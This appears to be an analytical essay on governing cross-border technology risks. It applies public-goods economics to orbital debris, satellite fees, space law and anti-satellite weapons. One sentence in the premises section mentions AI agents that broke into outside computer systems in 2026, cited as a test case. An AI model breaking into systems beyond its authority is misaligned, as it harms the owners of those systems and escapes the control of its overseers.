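# Governing Technologies Whose Risks Cross Borders: AI, Chips, Cyber, Drones and Satellites

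## The argument about shared risk and the economics behind it

Governments treat advanced technology largely as a source of national power, and much of their policy on artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, cyber systems, drones and satellites aims to gain or keep a lead over rival states. Another line of thought starts from damage that such a lead may do nothing to prevent. Debris from a destroyed satellite threatens every operator's spacecraft, including those of the state that destroyed it, and malicious software released against one country can halt companies in many others. Writers on such cases borrow most of their tools from the economics of public goods, which economists first developed to explain taxation and national defence and later applied to alliances, epidemics and the climate.

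In *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kavanagh (2019) made an early argument about shared risk that covered digital networks, AI, biotechnology and space. She observed that most countries increasingly regarded these technologies as central to national security, while economic integration was making their effects far less local. She expected uncoordinated national rules to be ineffective, but thought competition between the leading powers was already fragmenting regulation and would delay the coordination she wanted.

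### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A technological lead protects a state against rival states. It deters attack and gives the state better tools if deterrence fails.
2. Some uses of advanced technology cause transboundary harm: damage that arises from activity in one state and falls on people or property in others, the leading state included.
3. Some failures carry systemic risk. They spread through connected systems, and the final loss is far larger than the first.
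4. Some of this harm is irreversible. Nobody can undo it at any acceptable cost within the time that matters to those harmed.
5. A lead does not by itself prevent such harm, because the harm does not depend on who is ahead.
6. Therefore a lead alone does not make a state safe.

The conclusion allows that a lead may be worth having, and it does not establish that cooperation would work. A case for cooperation requires, beyond step 6, the claim that states can supply the missing protection together, at a cost below the harm they avoid and without giving up more of the protection in step 1 than they gain. Step 5 can also be disputed, because a state that is far ahead may have the time and means to prevent an accident that a state in a close contest would risk.

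Orbital debris is a clear test of whether harm crosses borders and lasts (steps 2 and 4). Anti-satellite weapons test the same two steps, and also whether states will give up a useful weapon to avoid creating debris. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, tests the claim about connected systems (step 3). American controls on advanced chips test how much protection a lead provides (step 1). Step 2 is doubtful for drones and autonomous weapons, since much of the damage falls on the intended enemy. The race to build more capable AI tests step 5, because a lead might allow time for safety work or might only speed everyone up. The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 test steps 2 and 3 in a case where no hostile state was involved. The United Nations process on AI and the proposed AI treaties are relevant to the further claim about cooperation.

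### Public goods and free riding

Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) gave the modern definition of a collective good as one that each person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. Later economists added a second property, that nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it. National defence has both properties within a country, and a global public good has both properties among states. A club good has only the first, so its members can exclude outsiders and charge for entry. In *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations' economics department, Sandler (2023) lists the Suez Canal, air-traffic systems and the Intelsat satellite network as clubs that tolls or user fees can fund.

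Samuelson also worked out how much of a collective good a society should produce. It should keep adding units until one more would cost as much as everyone together would pay for it. A contributor acting alone stops much sooner, when one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to that contributor. Some contribute nothing and benefit from what others supply, which is called free riding.

A state can tax and conscript its citizens to supply defence, but no world government can do the same to states. Scott Barrett, an economist who has worked on treaties for decades, makes this comparison in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A treaty binds only the states that choose to join, and no outside authority will make them comply. It must therefore be "self-enforcing", as Barrett puts it in *International Cooperation and the International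 Commons*, meaning that each state must find it worthwhile to join and to comply.

*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) uses a teaching model that illustrates how much states lose by acting separately. In a simplified version, every state gains 1 from each unit that any state contributes, and a state that contributes x units bears a cost of x²/2. When ten states act separately, each does best by contributing 1 unit. The total is 10, and each state ends with 10 minus 0.5, or 9.5. If each contributed 10 units, the total would be 100, the cost to each would be 50, and each would end with 50. By acting separately, the states lose about four-fifths of the net benefit available to them.

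In this model, a treaty recovers little of the benefit lost when states act separately. Each member contributes as many units as there are members, because it now counts the other members' gains as well as its own. If one member leaves a four-member treaty, the worldwide total falls by 6 units but that member saves 7.5 in costs, so it is better off leaving. With three members, the loss and the saving are both 4, so no member gains by leaving and the treaty holds. Harstad notes that many real agreements have more than three members, and that economists have changed the model's assumptions in various ways to account for them. The model is better evidence of how strong the temptation to leave is than of how many states will sign.

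Keeping an agreement is a separate problem from joining one. Harstad finds that if cooperation collapses whenever the parties catch a member cheating, members keep their promises if the chance of detection is at least 1/δ − 1, where δ is the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff compared with the present one. At δ = 0.8, the parties must catch at least one cheat in four. At 0.6, they must catch at least two in three, and below 0.5 even certain detection is not enough. A government that thinks this year's contest will settle everything has a very low δ. Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, can therefore make up for only some impatience.

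Free riding does not stop a good from being supplied when at least one member of a group gains enough from it to pay for all of it. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called such a group "privileged". If three states value a good at 12, 4 and 2 and it costs 10, the first state will buy it and the others will enjoy it free. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, the group would still gain, but no state will pay for the good alone. Barrett's examples for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods are polio vaccine, which was worth its cost to the United States alone, and large physics facilities such as CERN, the European particle laboratory, which several states had to fund together. In a privileged group, the dominance that a state seeks for national advantage helps everyone.

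### Security as a public good

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) brought the theory into security studies. It treated deterrence of a common enemy as the public good that NATO produces, and asked how much of it each ally would buy. In its example, Big Atlantis places a higher value on defence than Little Atlantis does. If Big Atlantis would buy 10 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4, then once they are allies Little Atlantis buys none, because it already enjoys Big Atlantis's 10. Free protection may also leave Little Atlantis richer and lead it to spend part of the gain on defence, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its share.

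Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level. The tendency had clear exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent, and it was using forces against an independence movement in Angola, for a purpose unrelated to the alliance.

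Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from cases like Portugal's that allies who distrust one another, or who have private uses for their armies, maintain larger forces, and that the alliance as a whole may be no weaker as a result. A country pursuing its own advantage can thus produce a shared good as a by-product. The American military, for example, later built the Global Positioning System for its own use, and ships and telephones everywhere now rely on it. But the by-product can also be a shared harm, and the country's motive does not determine which it will be.

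They also noticed that the prospect of permanent harm weakens a state's bargaining position. The United States could not credibly threaten to disarm to make its allies pay more, because if the Soviet Union then took away American independence, any later savings would be worthless. The ally that values the protection most therefore has the least credible threat, and smaller allies can exploit this. The same logic should hold for any permanent harm. For example, a state with many satellites cannot plausibly threaten to stop protecting their orbits.

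### Three ways in which contributions combine

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that what counts is the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways, and that the incentive to contribute changes with them. A summation good depends on the total of all contributions, a weakest-link good on the smallest, and a best-shot good on the largest. Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 1:

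| Contributions | Summation | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 and 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 7, 3 and 1 (the largest contributor adds 2) | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 5, 3 and 3 (the smallest contributor adds 2) | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Two more units from the strongest state do nothing for a weakest-link good, but giving the same two units to the weakest state triples it. This is the most useful result for judging national advantage, because the leading state is the one that contributes the most. It can supply a best-shot good alone, but its extra effort on a weakest-link good is wasted unless it goes into helping the states that lag behind.

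Cuts in greenhouse gases are a summation good, since they have the same effect wherever they occur. Free riding has its usual result, which is that states cut too little. Sandler adds that when one state contributes more, others partly offset the increase by contributing less.

Disease eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all. Hirshleifer found that undersupply is milder for goods of this type. Each contributor knows that the others cannot make up for its shortfall and that everyone will be affected by it. This reasoning works best when contributors are similar. Sandler expects an efficient result if states have the same tastes and incomes, and recommends building up the capacity of poorer states where these differ.

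Eradicating smallpox brought large benefits but was hard to fund. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods uses estimates that about $100 million of international assistance over roughly ten years saved the world $1.35 billion a year thereafter. The benefits were 459 times that outlay. Yet donors gave little more than the World Health Assembly required, the countries where smallpox was still endemic paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home, and the campaign nearly failed.

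Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is worse for best-shot goods than for summation goods, whereas Barrett expects states to supply many best-shot goods, such as defence against asteroids. The difference comes from how alike the states are. If several states could each do the job, they may all wait for another to do it. A state that is much richer than the others, or has much more at stake, forms a privileged group by itself, meaning that it gains enough to supply the good alone. Sandler accordingly lists inequality between states as a help to best-shot goods, and a more equal distribution of income as a help to weakest-link goods. Whether a world with one technological leader is safer than a world of equals therefore depends on the type of good.

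Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three types in a laboratory. The subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed the theory when they moved in sequence, but they made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome when they had to choose at the same time. Students in a laboratory differ greatly from governments, but the difference between the two set-ups fits the expectation that it helps to see what others have done.

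Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found that cross-border problems often fall between the pure types. The smallest contribution counts most in a "weaker-link" good, though effort above it still helps, and the largest counts most in a "better-shot" good, though smaller ones add something. Their examples include computer viruses. A company that patches its machines gets some protection even if its suppliers do not patch theirs.

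### Mutual restraint

From the late 1990s, Sandler, Barrett and the development economist Inge Kaul extended this work from alliances to epidemics, financial crises and the environment. Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, first published in 2007, added a class of goods that is important for weapons and risky research. Its chapter on "mutual restraint" covers goods that consist of states not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's table of types, where the examples of restraint are the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear tests and on some biotechnology research.

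Restraint resembles a weakest-link good, since one violator can spoil it, but the last state to comply faces the opposite incentive. When every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one gains a great deal by doing the same, because it too can stop vaccinating. But a country has the most to gain from keeping a weapon when all the others have given it up. Barrett's table therefore lists restraint as hard to enforce, though it needs no financing. A test ban, for example, requires no funding, but each party must give up a national advantage.

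The table also includes coordination problems, in which each state wants to do what the others do. Sweden moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road in 1967 to match its neighbours, without needing a treaty to compel it. Negotiators can sometimes turn a harder problem into a coordination problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Once enough trading partners had joined, joining became the better choice for the rest.

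Restraint without such penalties has relied on norms. AI Impacts, following Barrett, points to the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, although nuclear powers have since fought non-nuclear states and might have gained from using them. The taboo took hold because governments on all sides understood what nuclear war would mean. A similar taboo is harder to establish for a technology whose dangers are still in doubt.

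### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when an action is irreversible and better information is on the way, a decision-maker who compares only average gains and losses will act too soon. That comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, which is lost once the decision-maker acts.

Suppose a state can take an action that gains 10 but carries a one-half chance of a permanent loss of 15. Acting now is worth 10 minus 7.5, or 2.5, so it passes the usual test. But if the state can learn by waiting whether the loss will occur, it can act only when the action is safe. Half the time it gains 10 and half the time it does nothing, so waiting is worth 5, minus whatever the state gives up by delaying. Waiting is better as long as that amount is less than 2.5. Waiting has this extra value only because the loss would be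 permanent. If the state could easily reverse the action, it would learn just as much by trying it.

The calculation changes if a rival may take the gain while the state waits. Let p be the chance that it does, ignoring any other losses from delay. If the harm stays within the rival's territory, waiting is worth 5 − 5p, and rushing is better once p exceeds one half. If the harm crosses the border, the waiting state both loses the gain and suffers the damage. Waiting is then worth 5 − 12.5p, and rushing is better once p exceeds one fifth. Shared harm therefore makes a state acting alone more inclined to rush, even though it ought to be a reason for caution.

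When the rival reasons in the same way, both lose. Let each state pay 1 for waiting, let them split the gain if they move together, and let the loss of 15, if it comes, fall on both. The table gives the average result for one of the two states:

| | Rival waits | Rival acts now |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| State acts now | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Each state does better by acting, whatever its rival does, so both act and each ends with −2.5, although each could have had 1.5 if both had waited. This is the prisoners' dilemma. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for acting early would make waiting the better reply to a rival who waits, but not to a rival who acts. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the penalty would turn the problem into one of coordination, in which each state holds back if it trusts the other to do so.

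This argument depends largely on the assumption that the danger lies in the technology itself, so a second state that goes ahead adds nothing to the risk. If each project instead carried a separate chance of the loss, a state that followed its rival would gain 5 but add 7.5 to its expected loss. It would do better to stay out, even after losing the race. Which case a particular technology more closely resembles is an empirical question, and the answer should change what a government does.

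Learning is also slower and less tidy than in the example. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that states cannot agree on strong rules for a new technology because they are unsure of its effects and hold very unequal shares of it. Both obstacles shrink with time, but meanwhile industries, laws and habits grow up around the technology and make it hard to change. Early rules tend to be weak, and later ones mostly harden them, as Rabitz illustrates with nuclear power and synthetic biology. Arrow, Fisher and Henry used waiting to mean holding off on the irreversible act itself. A government that postpones regulation while companies keep deploying the technology is not waiting in that sense, and it may lose the option before the evidence arrives.

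### Who pays and who decides

The main objection to this argument is political. States disagree about what a global public good should look like, who should pay for it and who should decide, yet the term suggests that everyone wants the good and only selfishness stands in the way. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, reports that readers of an earlier volume raised these points, asking who decides whether a good is public and who decides what to make global. It concedes that a good can take a form that helps some and burdens others. Procedures for handling international financial crises have at times burdened borrowers more than lenders, and global rules on intellectual property have narrowed choices that countries used to make for themselves.

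They reply that "public" is mostly a status that societies confer, so the people a good affects should have a say in whether it counts as public. They propose that those who decide about a good should be the same people it affects. They also believe that many disputes over global goods come more from muddled concepts and technical confusion than from opposed interests.

The proposal about matching is sound as a standard, but it does not explain why those who now make the decisions would agree to share that power. In UN peacekeeping, as Barrett describes it for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the permanent members of the Security Council choose which operations to support and pay most of the cost. Missions get funded because the countries that pay also decide. Spreading the costs more widely increases the pressure to change the voting rules or the membership. Compensation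 does not simply settle the matter either because, as Harstad points out, countries may bargain harder for it or send negotiators who are reluctant to agree.

Using the concept more narrowly answers part of the objection. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* that has the same title, Anomaly (2009) finds the framework persuasive for disease and the ozone layer but stretched too far when Barrett applies it to human rights and genetic enhancement. Anomaly would keep it for outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments. Fewer collisions in orbit would probably pass that test. A ban on testing a weapon is a less clear case, because it spares every state further damage but also preserves the lead of those that have already finished their tests.

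## Debris in low Earth orbit

Low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 km above the ground, holds most of the world's working satellites. By October 2026, more than 15,800 satellites were working, and over 10,000 of them belonged to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX (Whitt, 2026, *Space is getting crowded. Here's the latest satellite report*). By the end of 2025, 109 countries had placed at least one satellite in orbit, according to the OECD's *Managing vulnerabilities, dependencies and sustainability risks of the space economy* (2026). A fragment from any country's spacecraft can destroy another country's satellite.

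### How one collision leads to more

In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA argued that colliding satellites would produce fragments, each of which would make further collisions more likely. A belt of debris would then grow around the Earth, much as the asteroid belt formed, according to some theories. They calculated that the debris belt could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the following century.

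Collisions in orbit are destructive because objects in crossing orbits typically meet at about 10 km per second. At that speed, a 1 kg fragment carries 50 million joules. Engineers commonly assume that a collision shatters a satellite if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass, so this fragment could shatter a satellite of 1.25 tonnes. The pieces fly off at slightly different speeds and spread out along the original orbit within days. Over the following months and years, their paths drift apart until they surround the Earth in a shell.

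Expected collisions increase faster than the number of objects because they depend on the number of pairs that could collide. A thousand objects make about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand make about 2 million, so doubling the number of objects in an orbital shell roughly quadruples the expected collisions.

Whether one collision sets off a chain reaction depends on how many further collisions its fragments cause before they fall out of orbit. Suppose a collision makes 1,000 fragments big enough to shatter a satellite, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of hitting one. If the fragments stay up for five years, they will cause 0.05 further collisions on average, and the chain will die out. If they stay up for 200 years, they will cause two, and each of those will cause two more. The debris will then keep multiplying, though each round of collisions may take a century or more.

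In February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, collided about 790 km above Siberia. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, and it left some 2,000 fragments large enough to track. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) still lists each satellite's fragments as a separate category in its statistics on close approaches during 2025. So far, however, ESA attributes most fragments to break-ups other than collisions, and in 2024 failures, mainly in propulsion systems, added more than 3,000 catalogued pieces.

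### How long debris stays up

Only air resistance brings debris down without help. Even at 400 km a trace of atmosphere remains, and an object moving through it loses energy and sinks into thicker air, where it loses energy faster. The air thins quickly with height, as the densities below, from the US Standard Atmosphere of 1976, show. The times are rough because light, flat pieces fall sooner than dense ones and the upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active.

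| Altitude | Air density compared with 400 km | Typical time before debris falls |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 km | 1 | Months to a few years |
| About 800 km | 1/250 | A century or more |
| About 1,000 km | 1/800 | A thousand years or more |

Debris at 400 km is not irreversible harm, because operators can wait for it to fall. Waiting is impractical at 800 km, where a fragment can stay up for 150 years, more than 18 times the eight-year working life that ESA's simulations assume for an ordinary satellite. Debris created at 1,000 km this year could still be a hazard in 3000. It will also cross every lower orbit as it falls, including those that operators considered safe.

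### The 2026 projections

ESA has published an annual *Space Environment Report* since 2017. Its summary of the 2026 edition counts more than 300 launches and over 4,000 new payloads (satellites and other craft launched to do a job in space) in 2025 (ESA, 2026). More than ten payloads were added each day, while a little over three intact satellites or rocket bodies re-entered the atmosphere. Most debris is too small to track. The OECD, using ESA's figures, puts the number of regularly tracked objects at 45,860 and of pieces between 1 and 10 cm at 1.2 million.

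Nobody can predict particular collisions decades ahead, so ESA runs simulations. It starts with a database of the size, mass and path of each known object, and adds assumptions about what people will do. For the first issue of the 2026 report, published in May, ESA assumed that launches of ordinary satellites would repeat those of 2017 to 2025. For constellations, which are large groups of satellites that work as one system, it used published plans for deployment and replacement. It also assumed that explosions would continue at the average rate of the past 18 years, and that operators would successfully dispose of 70 per cent of rocket bodies, 15 per cent of ordinary payloads and, where ESA had no better figure, 90 per cent of constellation satellites. The simulation then moves every object forward in time, and chance determines which ones collide. ESA runs each scenario 100 times because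 the results vary a good deal from run to run.

In one ESA scenario, launches stop completely and explosions fade away over 18 years, yet the amount of debris still grows because objects already in orbit keep colliding. This is the most robust of ESA's findings because it does not depend on any forecast about the satellite industry.

The outlook is much worse if present behaviour continues. The May issue projected this scenario over 200 years. In September, ESA shortened the period to 100 years and still projected a runaway rise in the number of objects and collisions. Ruher (2026), in *Bientôt une catastrophe en orbite*, attributes the shorter period to how fast conditions in orbit are changing.

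ESA summarizes the projections in a "health index". For each object, it multiplies the chance of a catastrophic collision by the harm that the fragments would do to working satellites, and adds up the results. ESA's *Sounding the alarm*, which introduced the index, proposes a value of 1 as the limit for long-term sustainability. That limit corresponds to 2014 launch traffic with nine in ten spacecraft leaving orbit within 25 years. ESA concedes that any such target is a subjective choice.

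The May issue put the index at 4. In September ESA announced that the long-term effect of current activities had become an order of magnitude worse in a single year. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *歐盟太空總署警告* that the index rose from about 4 to 50. Break-ups in 2025 added comparatively few fragments, so new debris cannot account for the rise. Because the index projects the long-term effect of current activities, a change in the expected number of satellites can alter it substantially. Some of the rise may also come from improvements to the analysis, which ESA had said in May it would make.

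The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) does similar work with a wider membership. The American, Russian, Japanese and European space agencies founded it in 1993, and nine more agencies have since joined, including those of China and India. In *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability*, Graham Turnock (2026), a former head of the UK Space Agency, describes the committee's 2026 status report. He writes that the committee also compared continuing current behaviour with halting all launches, and that the results show better conduct on future missions will not by itself determine the condition of the orbit. The report also tracks compliance with the debris guidelines (UK Space Agency, 2026).

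ESA belongs to the IADC, so the two reports are not independent checks on each other. The committee's report matters mainly because the space agencies of rival states worked out a common account of the danger. That agreement bears on uncertainty about effects, which Rabitz named as one of two obstacles to strong rules on a new technology.

### How near is a cascade?

Specialists disagree more about how fast debris will increase than about whether it will. In *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris* (2006), Liou and Johnson of NASA simulated what would happen if launches stopped. They found that the amount of debris would stay roughly level until about 2055, after which new fragments would outnumber those falling out of orbit. In 2013 the IADC published a comparison of six agencies' models, which assumed that operators would follow the disposal guidelines 90 per cent of the time and that nothing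 would explode. Debris in the models still grew by about 30 per cent on average over 200 years. Kessler wrote in 2009 that he had never meant a cascade that would play out in days or months.

ESA's new projections are far steeper than these, chiefly because they include the constellations. They are also sensitive to how reliably operators dispose of retired satellites. If a constellation retires 2,000 satellites a year, a disposal success rate of 90 per cent leaves 200 dead satellites in orbit, compared with 20 at 99 per cent. The constellation's altitude matters just as much, since a satellite that fails at 450 km soon falls out of orbit anyway.

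Part of the disagreement comes from treating two danger zones as one. Between 400 and 600 km, working satellites are crowded together and steer to avoid collisions. According to the OECD, SpaceX reported more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in 2025, up from about 200,000 the year before. If a solar storm or a software fault stopped the steering, collisions could follow quickly, but most of the debris would fall out of orbit within years. Around 850 km, where ESA finds a concentration of risk, the main danger is old rocket stages and dead satellites that cannot steer. Collisions there will be rare for a long time, but their debris will stay in orbit for centuries.

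### Why operators launch too much

Each operator receives all the income from a new satellite but bears only part of the risk it adds. Suppose an operator owns a tenth of all satellites and can earn 1.0 million a year from one more, which would raise everyone's expected losses by a total of 2.0 million a year. The operator's share of those losses is 0.2 million, so it gains 0.8 million a year by launching, although the world as a whole loses 1.0 million.

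A fee of 1.8 million, equal to the losses that fall on others, would stop the launch. Any fee above 0.8 million would do the same, but a fee of 1.8 million also leads to the right decision for other satellites. A satellite that earns 2.5 million is worth launching even after the full 2.0 million of losses, and its owner would keep 0.5 million after paying the fee and bearing its own share of the losses.

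Whether an operator gains by launching depends on its share of satellites. With half of them, it would bear 1.0 million of the losses and gain nothing. Starlink, which has about 63 per cent of working satellites by Whitt's count, would bear nearly 1.3 million and hold back even without a fee. Dominance can therefore encourage care, as in Olson's privileged group. But a newcomer has few satellites to lose, and the leader's restraint may only leave room for it to launch. The leader also doesn't bear the losses of people who will want to use the orbit after the company has gone out of business.

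Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) built this reasoning into a model of the whole sector in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*. The physical part of the model tracks satellites, debris and collisions. In the economic part, any firm may enter, and firms keep launching until another satellite would no longer cover its costs. Firms consider the risk to their own satellites but ignore the risk they create for others. The model compares the resulting launches with those that would maximize the industry's total value, and derives the fee that would lead firms to choose the latter.

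The fee is a yearly charge on each satellite in orbit, so an operator can stop paying by bringing its satellite down. In the model, the best fee rises by about 14 per cent a year, reaching about $235,000 per satellite in 2040, and it increases the long-run value of the industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion. Clearing debris by technical means is less effective, because a cleaner orbit attracts more launches until the added risk cancels the gain.

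These sums rest on limited data. Rao told ZME Science that he and his colleagues knew a good deal about where objects are and when they will fall but little about what individual satellites earn, so they used figures for the whole sector. David's *Crowded orbits* reports a World Economic Forum forecast that puts the direct cost of debris at up to $42.3 billion over the next decade. This forecast doesn't measure the long-run value lost to overcrowding, but the gap between billions and trillions suggests that much of the projected gain comes from expected growth in the industry.

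Later work has also questioned the assumption of many small, similar firms. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* (2023), by Guyot, Rao and Rouillon, models a few large constellations that compete for both customers and orbital space. A regulator in such a market must deal with the operators' market power as well as the risk of collision, but a simple fee on satellites was designed only to address collision risk.

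The fee would not necessarily raise operators' profits, although Rao argues in TheScienceBreaker's *How to stop a tragedy of the space commons* that it would. If free entry competes profits away, the gain goes first to whoever collects the fee, and operators share in it only if the collector returns some of it. Choosing the collector is the harder political question. The fee also has to be roughly the same everywhere, or operators will register where it is lowest, as shipowners do. A state that stayed out would benefit from the safer orbit and also attract the business.

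### The law in orbit

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The treaty does not tax or ration orbits. Because the treaty makes states responsible, Turnock points out, there is no world regulator for space. Governments agree on principles through the United Nations and then apply them, or fail to apply them, through their own licences.

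Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, pays for its launch or provides the site must compensate for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not the state was at fault. For damage in orbit, the state must pay only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

The first rule's one well-known use followed the breakup of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, over northern Canada in January 1978. Radioactive debris fell across a vast area. Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and claimed about 6 million of that from the Soviet Union, partly under the convention. In 1981 the Soviet government paid 3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered less than a quarter of its costs, even though it could trace the wreckage to its owner and did not have to prove negligence.

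A claim over a collision in orbit would require proving fault and identifying who was responsible, and both are difficult. Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim after Cosmos 2251 and an Iridium satellite collided in 2009. Cosmos 2251 was dead and could not have moved, and no binding rule had required Russia to remove it or Iridium to avoid it. Often a victim could not even identify whom to claim against, because ESA reports a growing number of objects that observers can detect but cannot link to any launch or break-up. The prospect of paying damages therefore does little to discourage careless behaviour in orbit, though it does more to discourage behaviour that could cause damage on the ground.

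Governments have tried to limit debris with voluntary standards. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) issued its first debris guidelines in 2002. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted a set based on them in 2007, asking operators to limit the debris they release, prevent break-ups and avoid leaving dead spacecraft in busy orbits. In 2019 the UN committee added 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which also cover registration, sharing information and checking for possible collisions. Neither UN set is legally binding unless a government writes it into national rules.

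The IADC set a limit of 25 years for satellites to leave low Earth orbit after their missions. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio, adopted a five-year limit for satellites that would re-enter the atmosphere uncontrolled. ESA adopted the same limit for its own projects in 2023 and capped the chance of a collision before re-entry at one in a thousand. If operators retired 4,000 satellites a year and each satellite stayed in orbit for the full time allowed, there would be 100,000 dead satellites in orbit at any time under the old limit and 20,000 under the new one.

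The American rule also covers foreign operators that want to serve customers in the United States. Its large market gives the country influence over satellites it did not launch, and in this case that national advantage also benefits other countries. Few governments would have to act. Two American companies, one Chinese provider and one Russian provider accounted for over four-fifths of orbital launches in 2025, according to the OECD.

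### Why compliance improves while the orbit gets worse

Operators follow the guidelines more often than they used to. Over the past decade, the share of rocket bodies that re-enter under control after launch rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent, according to the May ESA report. Many satellites comply without doing anything, because constellations fly so low that air resistance will bring down almost 90 per cent of their satellites within 25 years. The improvement is therefore due partly to lower orbits and only partly to careful disposal.

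The number of dead satellites left in orbit can rise even when operators dispose of a larger share of them, because they are launching more. If operators dispose of 90 out of 100 satellites, ten remain, but if they dispose of 3,960 out of 4,000 (99 per cent), 40 remain. The heaviest craft, which would produce the most fragments if they broke up, also have the worst disposal record. Of payloads over 1,000 kg that have ended their missions since 2020, only 57 per cent are on course to leave orbit within 25 years.

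Most of the danger comes from objects to which new rules do not apply. Rocket bodies account for 65 per cent of ESA's index, inactive payloads for 30 per cent, and constellations for 3 per cent. This breakdown may understate the risk from active satellites, because it assumes that operators will successfully dispose of nine in ten of them. But even if every future operator behaved perfectly, the old rocket stages would remain in orbit.

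Turnock argues that every operator can meet its licence conditions while their combined activity still exceeds what the orbit can bear, because each licence covers a single mission. He wants regulators to define a sustainable orbit first and then adjust the rules to keep activity within that limit. This fits the economics, since the safety of an orbit is close to a summation good, which depends on the total of everyone's contributions. But governments would then have to divide a limited amount of orbital use between countries that already have thousands of satellites and countries that have one, which a purely technical standard does not require.

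### Who would pay to remove debris

ESA now considers active removal necessary to stop the growth in debris. Active removal means sending a spacecraft to catch a dead object and bring it down. The obvious targets are few. *Identifying the 50 statistically-most-concerning derelict objects in LEO* (McKnight et al., 2021) combined rankings by several groups of experts, and the top 20 objects were all Soviet-designed rocket stages of about nine tonnes each.

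Removing debris is expensive and benefits everyone with a satellite nearby. In 2020 ESA agreed to pay €86 million for a mission to bring down a single object of roughly 100 kg. A routine service would cost less than this first demonstration, but at the 2020 price, a charge of $15,000 a year on each of 15,800 working satellites would raise about $237 million, enough for only two or three missions a year.

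Making polluters pay for cleanup would assign much of the cost to Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, but no treaty obliges it to pay. The Liability Convention covers damage that has already occurred, so it does not apply to a rocket stage that has hit nothing. Charging today's operators would be easier to enforce, but they would be paying for debris that others left decades ago.

The United States has the most satellites, so it might find it worthwhile to pay for some debris remediation alone. NASA analysts estimated in *Cost and Benefit Analysis of Orbital Debris Remediation* (2023) that some methods, such as using lasers against small debris or nudging large objects off a collision course, could produce more benefit than they cost within ten years. Removing large old rocket stages would take longer to pay off, and so far governments have mostly paid to deal with their own objects.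 Japan's space agency, for example, hired Astroscale to inspect a discarded Japanese rocket stage in 2024.

Removing debris requires the consent of the state that registered it, as well as money, because Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty leaves that state with jurisdiction over its objects even after they stop working. Space has no equivalent of maritime salvage law, so an American spacecraft would need Russia's consent to remove a Soviet rocket stage. Russia would have reason to hesitate, since a spacecraft that can seize a dead object can also seize a working satellite.

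## Anti-satellite weapons and the talks to limit them

The United States and the Soviet Union began developing ways to disable each other's satellites soon after launching their own. Limits on such weapons are a case of mutual restraint. An attacker that fills an orbit with fragments or radiation endangers its own satellites as well as its enemy's, so it has a selfish reason to hold back even without a treaty.

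### Tests that harmed bystanders

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test named Starfish Prime. Most of the damage to satellites came later, from fast electrons given off by the bomb's radioactive remains. The Earth's magnetic field trapped many of these electrons in a belt around the planet, where some remained five years later. Satellites that crossed the belt received a dose of radiation on every orbit, which wore out their solar cells and electronics. At least seven failed over the following months, about a third of those then in low orbit. They included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the explosion.

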